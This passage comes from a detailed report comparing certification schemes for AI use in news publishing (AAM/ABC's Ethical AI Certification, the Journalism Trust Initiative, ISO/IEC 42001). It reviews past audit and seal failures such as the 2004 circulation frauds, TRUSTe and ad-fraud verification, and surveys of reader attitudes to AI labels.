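A JTI certificate lasts two years, and the auditor carries out a surveillance audit during that time. If the newsroom changes any of its answers, the system notifies the auditor, who decides whether to reassess the newsroom and may suspend its certificate. Complaints from outsiders can also lead to a new assessment. AAM's guide has no comparable procedure. JTI's system still depends on the newsroom's honesty. If the Harbour Gazette began publishing AI-written court reports and left its answers unchanged, the system would not alert the auditor.

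The newsroom pays for the audit, sometimes with help from donors, and JTI asks it to name any sponsors. The price depends mainly on the organisation's size. It is less clear whether the self-assessment is free. AOP's *ABC NAMED AS FIRST UK CERTIFIER FOR JOURNALISM TRUST INITIATIVE (JTI)* (2023), an announcement on the website of a British publishers' association, described it as free. However, the Alliance for Audited Media's *Promoting trust in journalism* mentions a membership fee for using the assessment tool.

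### What JTI asks about AI

Under clause 10.6 of the Journalism Trust Initiative standard, news content generated "wholly or partly" by algorithms, including AI, must be clearly labelled as such. The clause predates ChatGPT by three years. It is stricter than AAM's rule in one respect, because it has no exemption for text that an editor has checked.

JTI's wording seems to require a label on Editor & Publisher's ChatGPT-drafted articles, which probably don't need one under AAM's rules. It also seems to require a label on the Gazette's three-line summaries, even if an editor corrects them carefully.

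The clause is also vague. Taken literally, it could cover an automatic table of election results or an article in which software suggested one sentence. It doesn't specify what the notice should look like or where it should go. If an auditor accepted a single statement on the newsroom's "about" page, people reading an article would learn very little. AAM's definitions and advice on format are more useful to an editor deciding what to put under a picture.

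A newsroom must also state its policy on using algorithms to select and distribute news, such as in an app that chooses stories for each reader. AAM's general disclosure, by contrast, concerns generative AI.

JTI does not require a separate AI policy, staff training on AI, provenance metadata or a named person in charge of AI labels. Its definition of content excludes advertising, so the audit would not cover the car dealer's chatbot on the Gazette's website.

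JTI's ordinary editorial rules may be more relevant to the newsroom failures of 2025 than its AI clause. Editorial guidelines have to set clear expectations for contractors and other contributors, and should make clear who is accountable at each stage before publication. The Chicago Sun-Times would have struggled to name a staff member accountable for editing "Heat Index". An auditor who asked about bought-in supplements might have found the problem. But JTI doesn't check individual stories, so a writer like Margaux Blanchard could still fool a certified newsroom.

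### How many newsrooms hold the certificate

By mid-2026, more than 2,600 outlets in 135 countries were using the standard and more than 900 had published transparency reports, according to the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI). JTI says only that many of the outlets with reports went on to pursue certification, so the current number of certified outlets is unknown.

The available counts suggest that most newsrooms don't get that far:

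| Place and date | Stage reached | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, July 2023 | More than 80 had published reports | 16 |
| Latin America, April 2025 | 250 had begun the process | 14 |
| Ukraine, around May 2025 | 67 had published reports | 12 |

The worldwide count comes from the announcement of ABC's appointment. The other counts come from the Journalism Trust Initiative's *Two hundred and fifty media outlets across Latin America* and its article on a certified company in the Kharkiv region.

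In 2023 and in Ukraine, fewer than one in five outlets with reports had a certificate. If that proportion still held worldwide, there would be roughly 160 to 180 certified outlets. The proportion may now be higher, because donors have since paid for programmes that help newsrooms prepare for the audit.

Even so, JTI has certified far more publishers than AAM's AI programme, which had announced one by early December 2026. JTI started several years earlier and had money from donors, so the gap doesn't prove that publishers prefer it. AAM also benefits from JTI because it sells JTI audits. For example, it audited Colorado Public Radio, according to MediaPost's *Colorado Public Radio Wins Journalism Trust Initiative Certification*.

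### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023 and sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation tries to develop, supply or use AI responsibly. The standard covers responsibilities, risk management, evaluation and monitoring, as the accountancy body ICAEW explains in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025).

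If the Gazette applied for a certificate covering its automatic football reports, an auditor would ask who was responsible for the software, whether the newspaper had considered the risk of invented goals, how it monitored the reports and how it handled errors. The auditor would look for records showing that staff followed these procedures, but would not normally compare the reports with the real scores.

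A buyer who wants to know whether an AI system is accurate needs a different service, such as the one offered by BSI, Britain's national standards body, which examines algorithms, models and datasets to verify that a system performs as intended. The two kinds of audit complement each other because a test shows how an AI system performed at one time, while a management system should help the company notice if the AI later performs worse.

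ISO/IEC 42001 is also a general standard. It has no specific rules on news photographs, cloned voices or bylines, so a newspaper would have to write its own and show that it managed them properly. AAM's framework gives publishers more direct guidance on these subjects.

Integral Ad Science, which also holds AAM's certificate, is one advertising company with ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Meltwater, which monitors news and social media for corporate customers, is also certified. Meltwater (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025 and said its systems made 15 billion AI inferences (individual runs of a model on some input) a day.

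Meltwater told customers that the certificate meant they could trust the company to protect their data. That goes too far, because a certified management system can reduce the risk of a data breach but cannot rule one out. The announcement also does not name the issuer, which customers would need to know to judge the certificate's value.

Both companies sell technology, and it is unclear whether any newspaper holds the certificate. A local paper that uses one commercial chatbot probably doesn't need such an elaborate system, but a large publisher that builds its own AI tools has more reason to consider it.

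### Checks on the certifiers

In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It covers auditors' skills, independence and confidentiality, and how they carry out the audit. An audit can require knowledge of AI, auditing, ethics, law and the client's industry, and one person rarely has all of it.

When BSI published the British edition, it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers (BSI, 2025). Hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance, and BSI said many of the services came from AI developers, which raised concerns about independence. BSI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells standards and its certification business competes with those providers. But the British government has raised similar concerns.

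National accreditation bodies such as UKAS check whether certifiers meet the requirements. UKAS applies ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for management-system certifiers, and the newer rules for AI. Its assessors watch certifiers carry out real audits, and in September 2025 they were doing so in Britain, the United States, China and India.

At that time, UKAS listed seven certifiers that were close to completing the process, including BSI's certification business, Intertek and LRQA. Twelve more had applications under way. It is unclear how many had gained accreditation by December 2026. A company can get a certificate from an unaccredited certifier, so a company described as "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" may have used a certifier that nobody has checked. Customers can look for accredited certifiers in UKAS's online directory, CertCheck.

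ISO/IEC 42006 does not apply to AAM's certification. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, stressed that it covers only audits against ISO/IEC 42001 and is not a standard for every AI audit, "as can sometimes be assumed".

### The British government's doubts about quality

In its September 2025 roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which ABC has since entered. The market contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, but the department described the quality of the companies' goods and services as "currently unclear".

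The department gave several reasons. Technical standards for AI were still developing, so it was unclear what auditors should measure companies against. Some certifications were offered as proof of a person's competence in AI assurance, but their quality was hard to judge, and none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The department also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools might use metrics that could cause harm.

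Skills were another problem. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms relied on training their auditors in-house because practical courses were scarce and expensive. ABC's AI governance specialist, who spent months studying the subject, seems to fit this pattern. It also found that governance audits depend more on skills such as leadership and strategy, while technical assessments need deeper knowledge of AI systems. This is mildly encouraging for ABC and AAM, whose existing auditors are probably better suited to reviewing a publisher's policies than to testing a model.

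Auditors also have trouble getting information, because companies may be reluctant to share commercial secrets or may not know what an auditor needs. A newspaper can open its own records to an auditor, but it may have no right to inspect the training data or internal workings of a chatbot it buys from another company.

The department considered three ways to improve quality:

- *Professionalisation* would certify or register individual auditors.
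- *Process certification* would give a quality mark to a particular method, such as a bias audit.
- *Accreditation* would check whether an assurance firm was competent and impartial.

It favoured starting with professionalisation, but called a regulated professional body premature. It described the market as too immature for accrediting firms or certifying methods. Accreditation needs standards to check firms against, and few existed. Certifying a method could imply that experts agreed on it when they did not. AAM's programme faces a similar problem, since the IAB, the European Union and New York's legislators disagree about which AI content needs a label.

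In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Mallowah suggested that auditors could assess AI under ISAE 3000, a general international standard that accountants already use for assurance work, but said it was debatable whether this would be enough. Companies considering ABC's service could reasonably ask whether its auditors follow ISAE 3000 or a similar standard.

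The Institute for Advertising Ethics already offers a certification for individual advertising professionals, not auditors. They take a 90-minute, self-administered online course with tests and can then display an "AI Integrity Shield", according to MediaPost's *IAE Unveils 'AI Integrity' Certification For Ad Execs*.

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to carry out part of the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium's tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a study of the information auditors need.

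The trade association techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), its role is to represent companies that build, buy and use AI. These companies know what a practical audit looks like, but they are also the ones auditors will examine, so the consortium should take care that they don't weaken the code.

In early December 2026, the consortium was only about halfway through its first year. Its code will be voluntary, and nothing in its stated tasks would stop an unqualified firm from selling AI audits. The government website now labels the roadmap as a document of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, and that government's successor may have different priorities. For now, publishers largely have to judge the quality of an AI auditor themselves.

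### Whether anyone accredits AAM or ABC

There is no public sign that any outside body accredits AAM or ABC for the Ethical AI Certification. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American accreditor, has accredited AAM under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, but only for its JTI audits.

AAM prominently advertises that approval to publishers considering JTI. It would have good reason to advertise a similar approval for its AI certification but mentions none, so it probably has no accreditation for it.

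It is unclear whether ABC completed its accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065, which was still under way when it became JTI's first British certifier in July 2023. JTI's guidance for newsrooms names four certifiers, including AAM but not ABC. That list may well be incomplete, because RSF's *What's the Journalism Trust Initiative?* counts ten accredited certifiers. In any case, accreditation for JTI audits would not automatically cover AI audits.

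Under JTI, RSF and its partners created the newsroom standard, AAM audits American newsrooms against it, and the accreditation board checks AAM. For the AI certificate, however, AAM audits companies against its own framework. ABC's arrival might separate standard-setting from auditing in Britain, if ABC audits against a framework that AAM controls. But neither organisation would be a neutral check on the other, since both gain if the programme grows.

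AAM's accreditation for JTI offers some indirect reassurance about its AI programme, because an outside body has examined how AAM runs one certification programme and AAM probably uses some of the same procedures elsewhere. AAM could also ask the board to assess the AI programme. ISO/IEC 17065 looks suitable for this, and AAM already knows what such an assessment involves. AAM would probably have to state some things its guide omits, such as when it would withdraw a certificate, and this would help buyers.

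### Choosing between the schemes

The three schemes compare as follows:

| | Ethical AI Certification | Journalism Trust Initiative | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the standard | AAM and its members, with rules from the IAB | About 130 experts, on RSF's initiative | International standards bodies |
| What the auditor examines | AI policies, oversight and training, with a sample of AI content | Ownership, funding and editorial practices, including AI labels | The organisation's system for managing AI |
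| Who checks the auditor | Apparently nobody | Accreditation bodies, under ISO/IEC 17065 | Accreditation bodies such as UKAS, if the certifier is accredited |
| What the public can see | Names of certified companies, their general disclosures and labels | The newsroom's answers and its certificate | Usually the certificate, if the company shares it |
| Renewal | Yearly review | Every two years, with a surveillance audit in between | Normally every three years, with yearly checks |
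| Cost | Part of membership for AAM's publishers; unknown in Britain | Depends on size; donors sometimes help | The certifier sets the price |

Of ABC's two services, the Ethical AI Certification is the closer match for a British publisher whose advertisers keep asking how it labels AI images or supervises chatbots. It covers advertising as well as journalism, and it goes into much more detail on AI. JTI is a better choice if readers or funders want to know who owns the publication, who pays for it and how it corrects mistakes. JTI certifies only media outlets, so advertising agencies and technology suppliers can't use it.

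JTI may also be more useful to publishers with a large audience in the European Union. JTI says that the preamble to the European Media Freedom Act mentions it by name, and that the largest online platforms must give certified outlets notice and a fast appeal before removing their content. This may be a generous interpretation, since a preamble does not create duties by itself. Even so, EU law does not appear to recognize AAM's certificate in any similar way.

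A general newspaper like the Gazette should probably start with JTI, because most of what makes a newspaper reliable has little to do with AI, and readers can examine its JTI answers. If the Gazette later wanted the AI certificate too, it could reuse its editorial guidelines and complaints records as evidence, and should ask ABC whether one visit could serve both audits. It would also need to follow JTI's stricter wording on AI-assisted text and label its summaries, even if AAM's rules did not require it.

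## How earlier media audits and industry seals performed

The Ethical AI Certification is too new to have much of a track record, but AAM, ABC and other organisations have run comparable schemes for decades. Several of these schemes have had public failures or disputes, which give some idea of what an audit can miss.

### The circulation frauds of 2004

In 2004, four American newspapers admitted deliberately inflating their circulation, according to Slate (2004). They were the Chicago Sun-Times, the Dallas Morning News, Long Island's Newsday and its Spanish-language sister paper, Hoy. All four reported their figures to AAM, then called the Audit Bureau of Circulations.

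Newsday first put its overstatement at 40,000 copies on weekdays (7%) and 60,000 on Sundays (10%). Hoy's overstatement was 19%. AAM later recounted Newsday's sales for the year to September 2003 and found about 98,000 fewer copies than the newspaper had claimed, both on weekdays and on Sundays, according to MediaPost's *Long-Awaited Audit Shows Major Discrepancies In Newsday Circulation*. The actual daily circulation was 481,816, so Newsday had overstated it by about a fifth.

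By December 2007 Newsday and Hoy had paid advertisers about $83 million in restitution, and they agreed to forfeit another $15 million to the government, according to the Department of Justice's *Newsday and Hoy Agree to Resolve Criminal Inquiry into Scheme to Defraud* (2007). Nine former managers, employees and contractors pleaded guilty, including the newspapers' former liaison to AAM.

The Department of Justice's *Three Former Employees of Newsday and Hoy Arrested for Their Roles* (2005) describes the schemes prosecutors alleged. A delivery agency pretended to buy large numbers of Newsday copies and dumped most of them. Newsday told AAM that the agency sold up to 30,000 copies on weekdays and 50,000 on Sundays, when it never sold more than 7,000 on weekdays and 10,000 on Sundays. Newsday employees compensated the agency by paying it for made-up expenses. Hoy's New Jersey distributor reported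 daily sales of 6,000 copies, but sold 3,000 and destroyed the rest.

Besides reading the newspapers' summaries, AAM's auditors examined distributors' records, interviewed distributors and watched copies being sold. But Newsday and Hoy employees interfered with all of this evidence. According to prosecutors, the liaison told the New Jersey distributor to fabricate sales records. Before their interviews, distributors received a list of questions and instructions on how to answer. When AAM reopened its audit in early 2004, Newsday's managers invited the auditors to observe street sellers at more than 100 places on Long Island, then sent employees and other fake customers to buy several copies a day.

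The staged sales did not save Newsday, although earlier deceptions had worked. Editor & Publisher reported that AAM later recalled its audit report on the newspaper for the period ending September 2002.

These frauds are relevant to the AI certificate because AAM again relies on documents, interviews and demonstrations. A publisher could stage a demonstration of editors checking AI drafts far more easily than Newsday staged sales across Long Island. Auditors would also have less evidence to check afterwards, since an editor's failure to read an AI summary may leave no trace, while unsold newspapers leave delivery records and returns. AAM could reduce this risk by not telling the newsroom in advance which articles it will check.

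### What AAM and the newspapers changed

AAM censured Newsday, Hoy and the Sun-Times in July 2004. It ordered audits every six months instead of every year for the next two years and left their figures out of its semiannual report for a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit Board Censures Newsday, Sun-Times*. It also censured the Dallas Morning News, according to Poynter's *Ignoring the Elephant in Newspaperland*.

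By the time Saba reviewed the scandal for Editor & Publisher, AAM had cited six dailies for misstatements. Saba expected that efforts to prevent another scandal would seriously affect the reported circulation of many newspapers that had not been caught doing anything wrong.

Newsday and Hoy also required senior officers to attest personally to the circulation figures, made their finance departments jointly responsible for preparing them, and began regular field tests of distributors. Involving the finance departments seems especially useful, because the circulation managers had been reporting on their own success. A publisher with an AI certificate could similarly ask someone outside the newsroom to confirm its labelling records.

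In AAM's defence, an American Journalism Review columnist who had analysed the industry for more than 30 years wrote that circulation fraud had been rare. The columnist's firm was an AAM member, but the claim is plausible, and regular audits may partly explain why fraud was rare. AAM also named the offenders and made their penalties public, but its AI programme has no published equivalent.

### TRUSTe and adverse selection

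TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed on pages where people registered or paid. It renamed itself TrustArc in 2017 and gave Integral Ad Science (IAS) an AI certificate in 2024.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested whether sites with TRUSTe's seal were safer than others. He took about half a million of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large American internet provider, and judged each one using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave every sign-up form a different email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware.

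| | With TRUSTe's seal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. This held after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type of web address, and also when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

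Economists call it *adverse selection* when the people or companies most eager to join a scheme are the ones its operators should least want. A famous shop gains little from a privacy seal because customers already trust it, while an unknown site that plans to flood its users with junk mail gains much more. If the certifier checks applicants carefully, the bad site fails or doesn't apply. Without careful checks, bad sites may buy the seal more often than good ones.

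Edelman states the condition for a useful seal as a comparison of two probabilities:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test, because about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites in the study had it, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal.

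Edelman described TRUSTe's checks as weak. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

The problem also seems to have grown. None of TRUSTe's 28 certified sites in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 sites were by January 2006. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because Edelman had no historical data on how sites behaved and assumed that a site found untrustworthy later had always been untrustworthy. The pattern is still plausible, because reputable early members make a seal look valuable, and less reputable companies then want it.

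A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample (about 1%) found untrustworthy. Edelman attributes this to closer checks on applicants. Certified sites were less likely than uncertified ones to be untrustworthy, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimated risk was higher for certified sites, but this difference was not significant either.

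### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It said that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to make changes before it passed. It also said that it tested sites by submitting email addresses, and that it had publicly expelled Gratis Internet before New York's attorney general sued the company.

TRUSTe also disputed Edelman's examples. Of four sites he had criticised on his blog, it said two had left the programme and a third had never been certified but appeared on its customer list by mistake. The fourth was still certified.

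TRUSTe's best argument was that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. TRUSTe's website seal did not limit how much email a site could send or prohibit spyware in its downloads, so a site could follow the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman's study therefore does not prove that TRUSTe ignored violations of its own rules. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed.

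It does show that the seal was a poor guide to what users cared about. Most people who saw a "trust" seal probably didn't know that it didn't cover spyware. AAM could have the same problem if readers think "ethical AI" means that a publisher's AI-assisted articles are accurate, which the audit does not establish.

With only two certificates announced, it is too early to say whether adverse selection affects AAM's programme. The risk is greatest among unfamiliar websites that publish large amounts of AI text, since a respected auditor's seal would help them more than it would help a national newspaper. AAM examines evidence from every applicant, which should discourage the worst of them.

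### The missed annual reviews

In November 2014, TRUSTe settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. TRUSTe had told the public that it recertified companies every year, but the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these recertifications between 2006 and January 2013. The seals stayed on the companies' websites, so consumers could not have noticed the lapses.

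The FTC also objected that TRUSTe let clients keep calling it a non-profit in their privacy policies after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. It did not admit wrongdoing, and said that the problems were isolated and that it had carried out most of the reviews. The order, which the FTC (2015) made final the following March, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. It also required the company to give the FTC more detailed reports on its children's privacy programme and keep records of that work for ten years.

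The case is awkward for advocates of self-regulation, because the FTC had endorsed private privacy seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. A government investigation, rather than a complaint from a certified company, exposed the missed reviews. Certified companies had little reason to complain, since a missed review saved them time and they kept their seals.

AAM also promises an annual review, and nothing suggests it has missed one. AAM could make this easy to confirm by publishing the date of each company's latest review on the Assurance List.

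### The Certified Against Fraud programme

The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG) launched its Certified Against Fraud seal in 2016. The seal is for companies that buy, sell or deliver online advertising, and ABC is one of its auditors. The seal covers *invalid traffic*, meaning visits or clicks that advertisers should not have to pay for, mostly because they come from bots.

The industry divides invalid traffic into two kinds. *General* invalid traffic includes search engine crawlers and other bots that companies can recognise from standard lists. *Sophisticated* invalid traffic imitates people and takes more work to detect. A company with TAG's seal must filter both from all the billable transactions it handles.

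Unlike AAM's AI programme, TAG measures results as well as procedures. According to TAG (2024), invalid traffic in American certified channels stayed below 1% for the fourth year in a row. A certified channel is one in which several of the companies involved in a transaction hold the seal. For the study, the research company The 614 Group analysed 745 billion ad impressions (single displays of an advertisement) from January to June 2024. The study appears to be TAG's latest American benchmark.

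In Europe, TAG found 62% less invalid traffic in certified channels than in others in 2024. The rate in certified channels was below 1% for the sixth year. By March 2026, TAG had awarded 307 seals for the year to 196 companies across its four programmes (TAG, 2026).

The data behind these impressive figures came from advertising agencies and the measurement companies they use, so the rate includes only the bots that those companies detected. If 3% of impressions went to bots and the measurement companies recognised a quarter of them, the reported rate would be 0.75%, and the huge sample would not correct the error.

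TAG's European figures are also hard to reconcile. If certified channels had a rate just under 1%, a 62% reduction implies a rate of about 2.6% elsewhere. But according to PPC Land, TAG assumed 10.36% for non-certified channels in a 2025 report, and so estimated that advertisers had lost €1.19 billion in 2023. A rate of 2.6% would put the loss at about €300 million, which would make certification look less valuable. The 10.36% rate is for unfiltered traffic, but many companies without the seal presumably filter some of theirs.

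Scott Cunningham oversaw the creation of TAG's programmes and wrote a 2024 report on how much they had saved American advertisers. He joined AAM as its part-time chief product officer in September 2025, according to Murphy. His experience could help AAM develop ways to measure the results of its AI certification.

### Adalytics and the bots

In March 2025, Adalytics, a small company that analyses advertising data, published *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*. For this study, it obtained records from three bots that had crawled more than two million websites over seven years. Every visit in the records came from a bot, so any advertisement in them had been shown to a bot.

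Adalytics found that advertisements from thousands of brands and public bodies, including the US Navy, had been served to bots. Many contained code that referred to bot-avoidance services from IAS or its competitor DoubleVerify. One of the bots, HTTP Archive, openly identifies itself and has been on the industry's standard list of bots since 2013. ABC helps maintain that list.

It also looked at a tool that IAS supplies to publishers. The tool appeared to label bots as valid human visitors 17% of the time when they identified themselves as bots and 77% of the time when they did not.

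Adalytics cautioned that it was making no claim about how common the problem was or who was at fault, since one company may recognise a bot and another may serve the advertisement anyway. Its findings therefore do not disprove TAG's estimated rate of detected invalid traffic, but they do show that some companies' filters let known bots through.

The firms and the industry's standard-setters replied within weeks:

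- DoubleVerify (2025) said it had reviewed all 115 of the report's examples. It found no sign of its own measurement in 62 of them, and said it had correctly identified every impression for which it still had full data. It added that over 90% of the examples involved URLScan, a bot that does not identify itself.
- Integral Ad Science said it had flagged HTTP Archive as invalid. It had classified URLScan as either invalid or "Reduced Value Inventory", a category for traffic that may turn out to be invalid later. It also said that outsiders could not read its final decisions from the code Adalytics had examined.
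- The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) said that its standards require companies to remove invalid traffic after an advertisement appears, not before. It discourages blocking bots in advance without care, because this can show fraudsters how the detection works.
- TAG (2025) passed on the replies from DoubleVerify and the council, and elsewhere in the same newsletter repeated that certified channels keep fraud below 1%.

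According to DoubleVerify, TAG allows companies to filter bot traffic either before or after an advertisement appears, so showing an advertisement to a bot does not by itself break the rules. Compliance depends on whether the advertiser pays for it.

The evidence on whether advertisers paid for bot impressions is incomplete. Adalytics said that log files and invoices from some large advertisers suggested they had paid. DoubleVerify said it removes such impressions from the counts used for billing. The council could not settle the matter because its audits do not cover billing. An auditor working for TAG could settle it by comparing a sample of detected bot impressions with advertisers' invoices.

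A refund may not cover an advertiser's full loss. Jay Friedman, who runs the advertising agency Goodway Group, said in AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* that verification companies return their own fee but not the cost of the advertising space and data. A bot-detection specialist in the same article rejected several innocent explanations for why the bots were missed and called it "a detection failure".

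The council also disclosed that it had not audited the IAS publisher tool that Adalytics criticised, or IAS's service for avoiding bots before an advertisement appears. IAS planned to submit the bot-avoidance service for audit during 2025. AAM certified IAS's AI governance four months after the Adalytics report, but that certification does not show whether the tools recognised the bots.

### The lawsuit against Adalytics

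DoubleVerify sued Adalytics for defamation and false advertising. In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland allowed most of the claims to proceed, without deciding who was right (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor*). DoubleVerify mainly argues that Adalytics's report misled readers by leaving out what happens after an advertisement appears. The judge found this argument plausible enough to proceed but noted weaknesses, including that DoubleVerify did not allege that most of the statements were literally false.

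Adalytics says in its defence that DoubleVerify does not dispute the central finding that ads from DoubleVerify's customers reached bots, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics To Judge*.

Adalytics sells a competing service, so its research deserves scrutiny too. Still, outsiders found many of the problems with TRUSTe and ad verification, and a long lawsuit may discourage others from testing certified companies. AAM could help by saying it welcomes outside tests of companies with its AI seal and will investigate credible results.

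### When a seal tells buyers something

A seal is informative only if companies with poor practices often fail to get it. Suppose 100 publishers apply for a certificate, of which 80 supervise AI well and 20 do not. If the auditor passes 95% of the good publishers and 90% of the poor ones, a buyer who sees the seal can be about 81% confident that the publisher is good, which is barely better than the 80% the buyer started with. If only 30% of the poor publishers pass, the buyer's confidence rises to about 93%.

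AAM helps applicants fix their gaps, which complicates this calculation. TRUSTe likewise said that all its certified sites had made changes. If the changes are real, a high pass rate may mean that poor companies have become good ones. But a company that only writes a policy to satisfy the auditor gets the same seal as one that has changed how it works.

Buyers also need to know about companies that fail certification. TRUSTe published the share of applicants that did not pass, but AAM does not publish this figure. A public list of withdrawn certificates would be even more useful, because it would show that a company can lose the seal after earning it.

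TAG's record on this is unclear. In February 2025, members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to TAG that companies it had certified had helped deliver advertisements on a website known to host child sexual abuse material. In the summary of its 2025 compliance report, TAG says it investigated such allegations and arranged expert training for its members. The summary does not mention any company losing a seal.

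The date of the last review matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a newspaper could replace its AI tools several times between annual audits, while its printing and delivery arrangements may stay the same for years.

An auditor should also test outcomes. AAM recounted newspapers, SiteAdvisor gave websites new email addresses, and Adalytics used visits that it knew came from bots. Each had evidence that did not depend entirely on the company's own description of its work.

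AAM could design similar tests for newsrooms. With a publisher's consent, it could send editors a freelance article containing an invented expert and see whether they caught it before publication. It could also have the newsroom's AI tool summarise ten court reports, insert errors into some of the summaries and count how many the editors corrected. These tests would cost more than reviewing policies. A few cases would not give a reliable error rate, but they would show whether anyone was checking.

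### Who pays the auditor

In all these schemes, the companies under review pay for the review, directly or through membership fees. This is risky because, as Edelman (2006) explains, a certifier that earns money for each seal it issues gets nothing for rejecting an applicant. Strict rules may also drive customers to a more lenient competitor. BBBOnLine, which checked applicants more closely, had issued only 631 privacy certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

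AAM's pricing partly avoids this problem. Its publisher members pay the same membership fee whether or not they pass, so AAM does not earn more by approving a particular application. But a publisher that fails might leave, and AAM would then lose its circulation audit fees. If ABC charges for each AI audit, it should collect the fee regardless of the result.

The Media Rating Council separates the roles further. Companies pay for their own audits, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Adalytics. Independent accountants do the work, and the council's members review the confidential findings. The conflict remains because the company still pays, but the accountants know that the council's members will read their findings.

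ABC and AAM may also be stricter because buyers and sellers of advertising control them jointly. Publishers might prefer an easy audit, but advertisers lose money if the figures are false. A body run by publishers alone might have been slower to censure three newspapers at once in 2004. However, joint control did not prevent the frauds or lead to their early detection.

Auditing may work less well for AI than it did for circulation. Advertisers clearly lost money when they paid for 98,000 copies that nobody bought, but they may lose nothing if an unlabelled AI article attracts plenty of readers, and might even benefit from cheaper advertising space. Buyers can also be inattentive even when their own money is at stake. A former media buyer told AdExchanger that wasted advertisements persist partly because of "a lack of desire to be educated".

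Readers have the most direct interest in accurate AI labels, but the arrangement doesn't give them their own representatives. ABC and AAM could appoint a few people from outside the industry to a committee that sees the private audit reports and can object before a certificate is issued. These outsiders would be most useful when a publisher and its advertisers are both content with a weak label.

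## How readers and advertisers respond to AI labels and certificates

AAM tells publishers that readers and advertisers already want what its certificate offers. It reports in its *Assurance Outlook* that nearly 99% of news audiences expect human involvement when publishers use AI, and that 94% of advertisers want stronger safeguards. Most experiments have found that trust falls when publishers clearly disclose their use of AI, although AAM says research shows that it increases.

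### Who the 99% are

The 99% figure comes from a survey by the Local Media Association, an American trade body, and Trusting News, which helps journalists earn their audiences' trust. According to the association's *How should newsrooms use AI?* (2025), 1,417 people completed the online survey between 3 and 16 August 2025. The 21 participating media companies recruited respondents from their own audiences through articles, editors' columns and social media posts.

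Almost half of the survey's respondents were 65 or older, and almost half followed local news several times a day, according to the Local Media Association's *New research shows survey respondents want human involvement, guardrails, transparency* (2025). Lynn Walsh of Trusting News described them as probably the newsrooms' "most loyal subscribers". The association later called the survey "national" in *How news audiences feel about AI use by newsrooms* (2026), but the responses came from 16 states and Washington, D.C. Because the respondents chose to take part and were not typical news readers, the result may not hold for news audiences in general.

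The survey asked respondents how important it was to them that a human "was still involved" and reviewed content before publication. The 98.8% are those who answered "very" or "moderately" important. AAM's word "expect" changes the meaning a little, since a reader can consider human review important and still doubt that it happens. It is also hard to imagine many people calling human review unimportant.

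Other answers in the survey are less favorable to AAM. Some 47.6% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable with AI-assisted journalism that the newsroom had guided and verified before publication, while 37.1% said they would be comfortable with it. Some 46% found it unacceptable for AI to help reporters write first drafts, and 32% found it acceptable. Editor & Publisher, the first publisher with AAM's seal, uses ChatGPT for this purpose.

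AAM also says that more than two-thirds of respondents believe clear disclosure builds trust. The survey listed four things that might help build trust, and 68.5% of respondents chose a clear explanation of what AI did and did not do. The other options were a policy limiting AI, a promise to use it only behind the scenes, and a way to ask questions. The list did not include an outside audit, so the survey cannot show whether readers want one.

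### What a representative survey found

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, uses nationally representative samples. For its 2025 survey, YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Britain and the United States, according to the abstract of *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). The Reuters Institute reports these averages:

| How the news is made | Comfortable with it |
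|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Mostly by a human, with some help from AI | 43% |
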